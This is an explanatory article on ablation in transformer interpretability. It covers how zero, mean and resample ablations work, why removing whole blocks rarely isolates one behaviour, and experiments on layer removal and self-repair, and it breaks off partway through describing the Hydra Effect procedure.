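# Why removing large parts of a transformer rarely isolates one behaviour, and how targeted causal interventions compare

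## What an ablation is, and what makes one coarse

Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher takes a trained model, replaces the output of one part with a value that carries no information about the current input, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A language model might, for example, lose the ability to add numbers when a certain block is switched off. Whether this shows that the block does addition depends a lot on how much of the model the researcher switched off and what else stopped working at the same time. Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models.

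### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Many ablation experiments use GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The heads and MLP blocks are the model's components.

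The model first gives each token a vector, the sum of an embedding for the token's identity and another for its position. This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position which every layer reads from and adds to. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the work of an attention layer as a plain addition to this stream. With x for the stream as it enters a layer, h₁ to h₁₂ for the heads and m for the MLP block, one full layer of GPT-2 small computes

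x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

No component overwrites the stream, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula for what a head computes:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

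At each position, the head derives three vectors of length d from the stream: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key scores how relevant the second position is to the first. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the stream. An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers in the long list are the block's neurons.

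In GPT-2 each block works from a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. Removing one component's output from the sum therefore also changes the scale at which later components receive all the other outputs. After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

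### Replacing an activation

An activation is any intermediate value in the forward pass. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write A(x) for the value of a part A on input x. An ablation puts some other value a in its place, leaves the weights alone, and lets the rest of the forward pass run. The three common choices of a are:

- Zero ablation: a = 0.
- Mean ablation: a = E[A(X′)], the average value of the part over a reference set of inputs X′.
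- Resample ablation: a = A(X′), the value of the part on one other input, drawn from the reference set at random.

In each case a is statistically independent of x, and Li and Janson call such an ablation total. Adding random noise to A(x) is only a partial ablation, because some of the original signal remains.

The three can give quite different results. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 3.9 and 4.1 whatever the text. The neuron carries almost no information, and mean ablation barely changes its activation. Zero ablation shifts it by about 4, which may disrupt later components if they rely on that constant. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation for roughly this reason, since zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results in their experiments. Zero ablation can also put the model into an off-distribution state, meaning one that ordinary inputs don't produce.

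Mean ablation also requires choosing a reference set to average over. Averaging removes information that varies across the set but keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. They averaged over sentences of the same grammatical form with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated.

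The term "ablation" comes from biology, where it means the removal or destruction of tissue. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and inferred each part's function from what the animal could no longer do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the term in a 1974 tutorial on speech-understanding systems and was the first to apply it to technical systems, according to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025). A neuroscientist who sees a deficit after a lesion assumes that the damaged region contributed to the lost behaviour, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) places the ablation of neural networks in the same tradition. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a lesioned brain, a researcher studying a network can restore the removed part and run the same input again.

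Machine-learning engineers also use "ablation study" to mean retraining a system from scratch without one of its modules and comparing scores, usually to justify including the module. The retrained system can learn to compensate for the missing module, so the comparison helps show whether the design needs the module but provides little evidence about what the module does in a model that already has it.

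In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used both kinds of experiment to test their hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After seeing A followed by B, they raise the probability of B when A appears again. These heads normally need at least two layers to form. In the first experiment, the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough and trained new models, and the one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise lack. In the second, they knocked out the induction heads in small trained models during the forward pass, and in-context learning fell sharply. For small models without MLP blocks, they rated the architectural result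 as medium evidence and the knockout as strong causal evidence. From here on, "ablation" refers only to the second kind of experiment.

### From a whole layer to a single connection

Almost any part of the forward pass can be the target. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe a field that began with individual neurons and over time took in attention heads and whole layers. From large to small, the usual targets are these:

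| Target | What the ablation replaces | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Everything that one layer adds to the stream | 12 |
| Block | The summed output of a layer's heads, or the output of its MLP block | 24 |
| Head | The output of one attention head | 144 |
| Neuron | One number inside an MLP block | 36,864 |
| Direction | The part of an activation that lies along one chosen vector | No fixed number |
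| Connection | One component's output, as a single later component receives it | Depends on the method of counting |

Zero-ablating a whole layer skips it, since x″ then equals x. To zero-ablate a direction, the researcher picks a vector d of length one and replaces the activation v with v − (v·d)d, which leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. A neuron is the special case where d lies along one axis of the MLP block's long list. Ablating a connection is narrower in another way, because only one later component receives the substitute value while all the others still receive the true one.

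Coarse ablation covers the first two rows of the table and any large group of components. Targeted ablation removes a small part that the researcher chose for its link to one behaviour. The line between them isn't sharp, and a single head can fall on either side depending on the comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined models with 234 to 1,188 components, so one component is a small share of the model. But the same models have 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, several hundred for every component. They conclude that circuits (small sets of parts that supposedly carry out one behaviour) are "too coarse to isolate task-specific mechanisms" when the units are heads and whole MLP blocks. One MLP block in these models contains more than eight thousand neurons, and even a single neuron may serve several purposes because of superposition, the storage of more features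 than there are dimensions.

The size of an ablation also depends on how many parts it removes at once. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on their task when they knocked out any one MLP block other than the first, but could not do it at all when they knocked out every MLP block after the first. An ablation can also be limited to one position. They often replaced a head's output at a single token and left it running everywhere else in the sentence.

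### Measuring the damage

The task is indirect object identification, which a large share of ablation experiments use. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The model has to find the names, detect that John occurs twice, and output the other name. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The task suits ablation well because the answer is a single token and there is an obvious wrong answer to compare it with.

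Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gets the right answer, which usually means giving the right token more probability than any other. It is easy to understand, but it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. An ablation can remove most of the model's preference for "Mary" without changing accuracy, as long as "Mary" remains the most probable token.

Log-probability, the logarithm of the probability of the right token, captures that kind of gradual loss. It also changes for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as a general shift towards "the" or "his" as the next word.

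Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so it equals log p(Mary) − log p(John), and any change that adds the same amount to both logits cancels out. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. If an ablation cut the mean to 0.5, the odds would fall to about 1.6 to 1, and the right name would still have the higher logit on average.

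Logit difference compares only the two names and ignores every other word. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. Most of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7% probably comes from prompts on which the model ranked some third token above both names, though differences in the prompts could also contribute.

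Perplexity measures prediction over ordinary text rather than on a task. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

that is, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity shows that an ablation did harm but gives hardly any clue as to which ability suffered. Olsson and colleagues accepted a similar limitation when they measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. The measure covers every kind of text at once, and they acknowledge that it "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest".

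Studies also differ in what they compare the ablated model's predictions with. Li and Janson use the intact model's own predictions, while many others use the correct answers. Under Li and Janson's comparison, an ablation that corrects a mistake counts as damage.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Some damage is likely whenever a model loses capacity, so Li and Subramani measure necessity against a matched control, a random set of other parts equal in number and type:

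necessity = (accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the part ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

A positive value means the part matters more to the task than a random set of the same size. A value near zero is harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing only one changes little, even though removing both changes a lot.

A part is sufficient if it alone can restore or reproduce the behaviour. To test this, researchers usually reverse the necessity test, ablating everything outside the part and checking whether the model can still do the task. They often exempt some components from the ablation. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact throughout their main experiments, so the set of attention heads they identified could be sufficient only with all of those blocks still running.

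Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the target behaviour and leaves others alone. A researcher can measure it by ablating one part and comparing the damage across tasks, or by ablating different parts and comparing the damage to one task. Li and Subramani take the second approach. Their "specificity gap" is the drop in accuracy on a task when they ablate that task's own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task when they ablate other tasks' circuits.

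A drop on a single task is evidence about necessity, but not about the other two. Imagine two blocks, each of which takes accuracy on the indirect-object task from 80% to 20% when ablated. Removing the first also lowers accuracy on five other tasks by 2 points each, while removing the second lowers it by 60 points each. Anyone who tested only the indirect-object task would see the same result for both blocks and might well describe both as the place where the model handles indirect objects. That description would be wrong for the second block, or at best a small part of what it does. The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is a real example of this ambiguity. When Wang and colleagues removed MLP blocks one at a time, it was the only one whose removal severely hurt performance on the task. That could happen because the block deals with names in particular or because nearly every prediction depends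 on it.

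## Why one block serves many functions

When removing a transformer block makes a task fail, the block is more likely to support many predictions than to serve that task alone, because it writes many kinds of information at once and many later components use what it writes. Removing it can also disrupt components that did not use that information. A drop in performance on one task therefore usually reflects a combination of these effects.

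### One output, many readers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its result by another. If an early component writes with the matrix W_out and a later one reads with W_in, then, leaving normalisation aside, the product W_in W_out describes how much the later component picks up of what the early one wrote. Such a product exists for every pair of layers, however far apart they are. In GPT-2 small, 143 later components can directly read the output of the first MLP block. That output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative.

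What a block writes is itself a mixture. Researchers call a property of the input that a model represents a feature: the gender of a word, say, or the fact that a text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction, so that an activation is a weighted sum

activation = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. Zeroing the activation sets every xᵢ to zero at once.

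Most features in a block will have little to do with the behaviour a researcher is testing, but the behaviour may still need them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the landmark is the Colosseum, but also that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location. Ablating an activation does damage if the model needs any of this information from it. So if removing a block stops the model from saying "Rome", the block might store facts about landmarks, or it might only help the model track which language it is reading.

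Removing an MLP block can remove many features even if each neuron stands for exactly one feature. One block of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so removing it would in that case remove up to 3,072 features.

### Features that share neurons

In practice the sharing probably goes further, because the stream is narrow compared with what the model has to send through it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and so do the later layers that read from it.

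Superposition is one way around this limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With 20 features and five dimensions, a network whose features were always present stored only the five most important ones. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The overlap began among the less important features, which the networks arranged in pairs with exactly opposite directions.

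In the simplest case, a network stores two features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.6 and the readings are 0.6 and 0, which is right. They are also right if the values are swapped. They are wrong only when both features are present. For example, if x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, the readings are 0.1 and 0. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear together on only 0.01% of them, so the network can store a second feature without a second number and with few errors.

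An ablation that sets h to zero destroys both features. On inputs that contain only the first, h would seem to serve that feature alone.

Narrower ablations can still affect more than one feature. Suppose five features lie at equal angles in a plane, so that neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Removing the direction of one feature also shortens the vectors of its two neighbours by about 5% and those of the other two by about 41%. A real residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so feature directions can be much closer to right angles and any two can overlap far less, but there may also be far more features.

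It isn't settled how much of this holds for large models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues report that single neurons in large language models seem rarely to correspond to clean features, as superposition would lead one to expect. But their demonstration comes from tiny networks and synthetic data, and they say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) extend the idea from activations to weights, and they now see it as a central issue in moving from explaining one example to explaining a model more broadly. This uncertainty has less bearing on the case against reading too much into the removal of a whole block, since a block would serve many functions even if each of its neurons served only one. Superposition matters more to whether targeting single neurons would solve the problem.

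### Why zero is not a neutral value

Replacing a block's output with zeros stops anything from the block reaching the stream, but later components may rarely or never have received a zero there during training. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that a zero can be unusual enough to convey "a strong idiosyncratic signal" to them.

One such case is a constant that later components rely on, which Wang and colleagues call an implicit bias term. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, found heads that behave roughly like this. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue number sequences in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous term plus a constant. When they replaced the outputs of the middle layer's heads with their averages over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They seem right to conclude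 that these outputs hardly depend on the input. But it doesn't follow that the heads are less useful than the others, as they also concluded, because mean ablation still supplies the constant, and the final layer might well fail without it.

Removing a block can also substantially change how normalisation scales the rest of the stream. If the block's output has length 3 and everything else in the stream has length 4, at right angles to it, the whole stream has length 5. Without the block, the stream has length 4, so when a later component rescales it to a standard length, everything else becomes 25% larger than it would have been with the block.

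Tests on models with known circuits suggest that zero ablation does cause damage of this kind. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out an algorithm using a circuit that the researchers chose in advance. Under mean ablation, only parts inside the chosen circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation, parts outside it did too. The researchers acknowledge that training may instead have only partly succeeded, so that the outside parts perform some of the computation.

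In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) found that they could remove much more of GPT-2 small by replacing components with their average outputs than with zeros. The model's task was to predict the last letter of three-letter acronyms, such as the O of CEO. Working from the last layer to the first, they replaced each component in turn and kept the replacement if the model's predictions changed by less than a set threshold. With zeros, they could remove about 20% of the parameters (excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices) before accuracy collapsed. With averages, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, with only two of the 144 attention heads and all the MLP blocks still computing anything. They attribute the difference to zeros pushing later components off distribution. That is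 probably part of the reason, but they also took the averages over acronym prompts, so the replacements would have preserved whatever those prompts have in common.

Li and Janson measured this effect by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat one input as another or puts it into a state that no training input produced. For each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage on the indirect-object task. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero caused. Since neither value contains any information about the input, the other 88.9% can't be due to deletion. The best constant also caused only 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation. These figures are for single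 components on one task and don't directly measure the effect of removing whole layers, but they are evidence against treating the damage from zeroing a component as a measure of the information it carries.

Averages can also be abnormal. If an activation is always near +1 or −1, its average can be near 0, a value the model never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a similar argument for using activations from real inputs rather than zeros or averages.

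### Errors pass through every later layer

An ablation changes what a block adds to the stream, and then every later block computes on the altered stream. Write f_k(x_k) for what block k adds when it receives the stream x_k. The final stream is the sum of the original embedding and all these additions, so zeroing block k changes it by

Δ = −f_k(x_k) + Σ_{j>k} [ f_j(x̃_j) − f_j(x_j) ]

where x̃_j is the altered stream that block j now receives. The first term is what the removed block would have contributed directly. The sum is the change in the output of everything after it. Attention heads may give weight to different words because their queries and keys have changed, and neurons may switch on or off.

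GPT-2 small has 24 blocks if all the heads of a layer count as one, and its first MLP block is the second. Removing that block adds 22 terms to the sum, one for each later block, while removing the last MLP block adds none because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. Removing an early block can therefore cause a larger drop than removing a late one because more of the model comes after it, even if the two blocks have equally narrow functions. This could account for some of the damage that Wang and colleagues saw when they removed the first MLP block, though their result doesn't show how much.

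Not all terms in the sum necessarily reduce performance. Later components sometimes partly compensate for a missing output, and experiments on whole layers have measured this form of self-repair. Removing a component that makes a large direct contribution may therefore cause only a small drop in performance.

### A worked example

A made-up block with three outputs shows how these effects combine. The block writes along three directions at right angles to each other:

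- o is an offset, equal to 3 on every input.
- s is grammatical number, +1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular.
- t is topic, +1 if the text is about cooking and −1 if it is about sport.

Later layers turn these into three preferences, each measured as a logit difference:

A = 2s(o/3)

B = 2t(o/3)

C = 4(o/3)

A is the preference for a plural verb over a singular one, and B is the preference for cooking words over sporting words. C is something every text needs, such as a preference for complete words over stray fragments. All three depend on the offset. The results below are for a sentence about cooking with a plural subject.

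| Intervention on the block | (o, s, t) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation over balanced inputs | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Inputs are balanced when plural and singular subjects are equally common and the two topics are equally common, so s and t both average to zero.

A researcher who suspects that the block handles grammatical number, and who measures only A, will see the preference for the right verb disappear. Ablating the block also removes B, and zero ablation removes C as well. Mean ablation is better because it preserves C, but it still removes both A and B, so it can't separate number from topic.

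Zero ablation alone doesn't establish that the block writes grammatical number. If a researcher removed only the offset and left s and t in place, the block's output would be (0, 1, 1), and A, B and C would all be zero, just as they are when the whole output is removed. The information about number would still be in the stream at full strength, but the later layers could not use it. The same drop in A can come from losing the target function or from an abnormal state, and measuring A more precisely would not distinguish between them.

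The result also depends on the choice of reference texts. If they were all about cooking, t would average to 1, mean ablation would give (3, 0, 1), and the three preferences would be 0, 2 and 4, so only A would have changed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes this as a useful property of mean and resample ablation, because a well-chosen reference set can leave generic processing such as grammar undisturbed. The block in the example would still be as involved in topic as before, but the ablation would have left that part of its output unchanged.

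In the example, A, B and C depend on the offset by construction, but real layers may depend on such constants much less sharply. The example also has no layers that could repair the damage.

### When either part is enough, and when both are needed

So far a drop has been hard to interpret because the removed part does too much. Behaviours that depend on more than one part raise a separate difficulty. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with logic gates. Take two parts, P and Q, that feed into one behaviour:

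| What the researcher removes | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| P only | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| Q only | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
| P and Q | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

If either of two parts can produce a behaviour on its own, a researcher who removes them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither has any role. In transformers, this can happen when two heads perform the same function in parallel, or when a backup head compensates for a damaged one.

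If a behaviour needs two parts of a model, removing either one makes that part look responsible for the whole behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give the invented example of a model that continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Removing either one destroys the completion. The two drops add up to 200% of the behaviour, so they can't be read as shares of responsibility. If either part is enough on its own, removing them one at a time causes no drop, and the total is zero.

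Coarse ablation has an advantage when two redundant heads sit in the same layer, because removing all of that layer's attention reveals a dependence that removing either head alone would miss. The result still wouldn't show which heads mattered. If the two heads sit in different layers, removing all the attention in one layer could leave the behaviour intact.

### When removing a whole block could isolate one function

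A coarse ablation can still be specific. Suppose that, in the worked example, another block wrote the offset and the topic. Zeroing the original block would then change A to 0 and leave B at 2 and C at 4, and a researcher could correctly report that the block handles grammatical number. More generally, a coarse ablation is specific only if the target function is in one block, with no copy elsewhere, and that block does little else that other behaviours depend on. The replacement value must also be one that later layers can handle.

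Removing one component could affect only one function even though all components share the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that each attention head works with a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and that two heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap. A whole MLP block would have to meet much stricter conditions, because its thousands of neurons would all have to serve one function or do nothing that other functions need.

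Some functions seem easier to isolate than others. Li and Subramani compared the sets of heads and MLP blocks that matter for six tasks, and found large overlaps even between unrelated tasks. They then removed only the components in one task's set that were absent from the set it was being compared with. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks at least as much as the task itself. For addition, it removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. That is fairly specific, but the 25% loss is not small, and they removed selected components rather than a complete layer. The results suggest that the degree of sharing varies with the function, so researchers have to measure it in each case.

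Li and Subramani suggest that treating sharing as a problem assumes that different tasks should have separate mechanisms. Training could instead favour operations that many behaviours can use, and this may be part of how models generalise. For example, an induction head can continue a repeated pattern whatever the tokens are. A model that learned a separate mechanism for each pair of tokens would need far more components and would fail on any pair it had not seen. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, used one task to analyse a mechanism that suppresses certain items in the context, and found that it underlies many behaviours that involve retrieving information from the context.

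If that is right, heavy reuse is part of how the model works, and a good explanation should include it. The head in the "Nobel Peace" example is necessary for producing "Prize", but if it copies whatever word comes before, it will be just as necessary for many other phrases. A researcher who ablated it and tested only that phrase could not find this out.

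## Experiments that remove whole layers, and how the network compensates

Researchers have tested these arguments by removing whole layers from trained models and comparing the damage with that from other removals of the same size. The damage depends heavily on the position of the removed layers, and the remaining layers can compensate for much of it.

### Position and function

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares skipping attention layers with skipping random layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Six of the model's 24 layers use standard attention. The other 18 use linear attention, which needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of positions. The researchers skipped the six standard attention layers and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text,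 then did the same with five random draws of six layers.

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 |
| The 6 attention layers | 625 |
| 6 random layers, mean of 5 draws | 41,154 |
| The one draw that included layer 0 | 204,370 |
| The other 4 draws, mean | about 350 |

The 66-fold gap between 625 with the attention layers removed and 41,154 with six random layers removed is evidence about the position of layer 0, the model's first layer, and hardly any evidence about the function of attention. A single draw that included layer 0 accounts for more than 99% of the random total. Layer 0 uses linear attention, so removing the attention layers always leaves it in place. The four random draws that also left it in place did less damage than removing the attention layers did, but four draws are too few to establish that attention matters more than the average layer.

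Skipping a layer in this model also removes its MLP block, so the figure of 625 reflects the loss of six MLP blocks as well as attention. Borobia and colleagues could separate these effects in another model, Falcon-H1-0.5B. Each of its 36 blocks runs attention in parallel with Mamba-2, which also keeps a running summary, so they could switch off one path and leave the rest of the block running. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without Mamba-2. This comparison of the two mechanisms is fairer because both ablations remove the same number of parts at the same depths.

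These ablations don't tie either mechanism to a particular ability. Removing either one reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 57% to about 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 21.0% without the attention layers and 20.6% without six random layers, although the perplexities were far apart. Accuracy can't distinguish between ablations that all reduce a model to guessing.

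Layer 0 also adds a vector to the stream that is about twice as long as the one it receives, while the other layers add one about half as long as the one they receive, on average. Across all the layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, accuracy tended to drop more when the removed layer was one that changed the stream more (a correlation of 0.55). A random set of six layers matches the number of parts removed but not the size of the disturbance.

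### The same disturbance with its content scrambled

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control for size. They studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with blocks based on Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2. For each block they first carried out an ordinary mean ablation, replacing the block's output x with its average x̄ over 256 images. This adds a disturbance to the stream:

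Δ = x̄ − x

They then ran the model again with the block's output intact and added the same disturbance with its channels shuffled, a channel being one coordinate of the stream. If Δ were (3, 0, −1, 2), for example, a shuffled version might be (0, 2, 3, −1). Both have a length of about 3.7 and both enter the stream at the same point, but the shuffled one has lost its relation to what the block computed. Kousar and Zia call this a size-matched null. They averaged over ten shuffles per block and defined the content effect as

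C = accuracy with the shuffled disturbance − accuracy with the real ablation

A positive value means that losing the block's actual output does more harm than a scrambled disturbance of the same size.

In the smallest MambaVision, C averaged −0.016 percentage points over the 12 blocks, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ablating the most damaging block to remove, which an ordinary analysis would rank as the most important, lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while the shuffled disturbances lowered it by 1.29 points on average. The block's rank therefore seems to reflect a large disturbance at a sensitive point rather than anything specific to its output. Position also mattered when size was equal, as two disturbances of about the same length relative to the stream lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one block and 0.08 at another.

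Kousar and Zia ran the control on two image models that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to test whether it could detect a content effect.

| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Blocks with a clear content effect | Content effect relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision, smallest | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

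The last column divides the typical size of the content effects by the typical size of the damage, after a correction for noise. Real ablations do up to 4.2 points more damage than their shuffled versions in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T, so the test can detect content. But the contrast between models is partly a matter of scale, because a block whose removal does 0.1 points of damage can't have a content effect of a whole point. Relative to the damage, MambaVision's content effects are similar to Swin-T's, and only DeiT-Small's are clearly different.

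The shuffle can also be too harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling may move large values into channels that normally have small ones, which can put a model off distribution. As a check, Kousar and Zia flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels, which leaves every channel's magnitude unchanged. In MambaVision, this gave nearly the same average result.

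The method should carry over to language models, which also pass everything through a residual stream, and it needs only one extra forward pass per shuffle. The result for layer 0 of Qwen3.5-0.8B suggests that position effects can be at least as strong in language models. The numbers from image classifiers probably don't carry over, because a classifier makes one prediction per picture, whereas a language model may write hundreds of tokens that depend on one another. Kousar and Zia also used mean ablation and left the MLP blocks running, while studies of language models often skip the whole layer. The size of the content effect therefore needs to be measured separately for each language model.

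### When the model can hardly use language at all

Another problem is that an ablated model that has lost most of its abilities will fail almost any test. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, which links language models to brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They fitted linear models that predict each person's brain activity from a language model's final-layer activations, and asked which parts of the language model the predictions depend on.

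One study estimated how important each weight was for each of three languages, identified a "core" that was important for all three, and set the top 1% of these weights to zero. The weights came from every layer, so this wasn't a layer removal, but it was at least as destructive. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity fell by an average of 60% across six models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than the roughly 150,000 it would get by ignoring the text and guessing uniformly over its vocabulary.

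Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this general loss of capability is a confound. The brain predictions might have failed because the ablation removed something that brains and models share, or because the activations no longer represented much. Two findings partly address this concern. Zeroing the same number of random weights harmed the predictions less, and the losses were concentrated in brain regions that process language. However, the random control matches the number of weights removed, not the damage to the model. The intact models also predicted the language regions best, so predictions there could fall furthest under any kind of failure. The researchers propose better tests, such as removing different sets of weights that raise perplexity by the same amount.

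Their second experiment is more informative because the models kept working. They zeroed weights that were especially important for one language, and predictions worsened most for native speakers of that language. The effects were smaller, and weights for English and French affected speakers of both languages. But a general loss of capability can't easily explain why the worst-affected group depended on which weights they zeroed.

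### Small damage read as no function

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part does nothing because removing it changes little. The idea that many parts are dispensable goes back at least to 2019, when *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig) showed that researchers can ablate individual attention heads without much loss of performance. This result is useful for making models smaller or faster, but it doesn't establish whether the removed heads had a function. The answer to that depends on what the test measures.

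*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed heads from GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, choosing heads whose removal left perplexity on Wikipedia text the same or better. The heads were redundant by that measure, but without them the models reproduced fewer passages of their training data word for word, so at least some of these heads contributed to memorisation. Removing random heads from GPT-2 XL reduced memorisation further, but it also raised perplexity from 10 to 147, so the extra reduction could easily have come from general damage.

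The scoring method can also change which layers appear to matter, even when the questions stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When they let the model write out its answer, removing middle and late layers also substantially lowered performance.

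### Self-repair

A part can also seem unimportant because other parts make up for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and followed the same steps for each layer:

1. Run the intact model and convert each layer's output into logits with the unembedding matrix. This gives the layer's direct effect, the amount it adds to the logit of the model's preferred token without the help of later layers.
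2. Replace the output of one attention layer or MLP block with its value on another prompt, and average the results over 15 such prompts.
3. Compute the direct effects of all later layers again and add up the changes.

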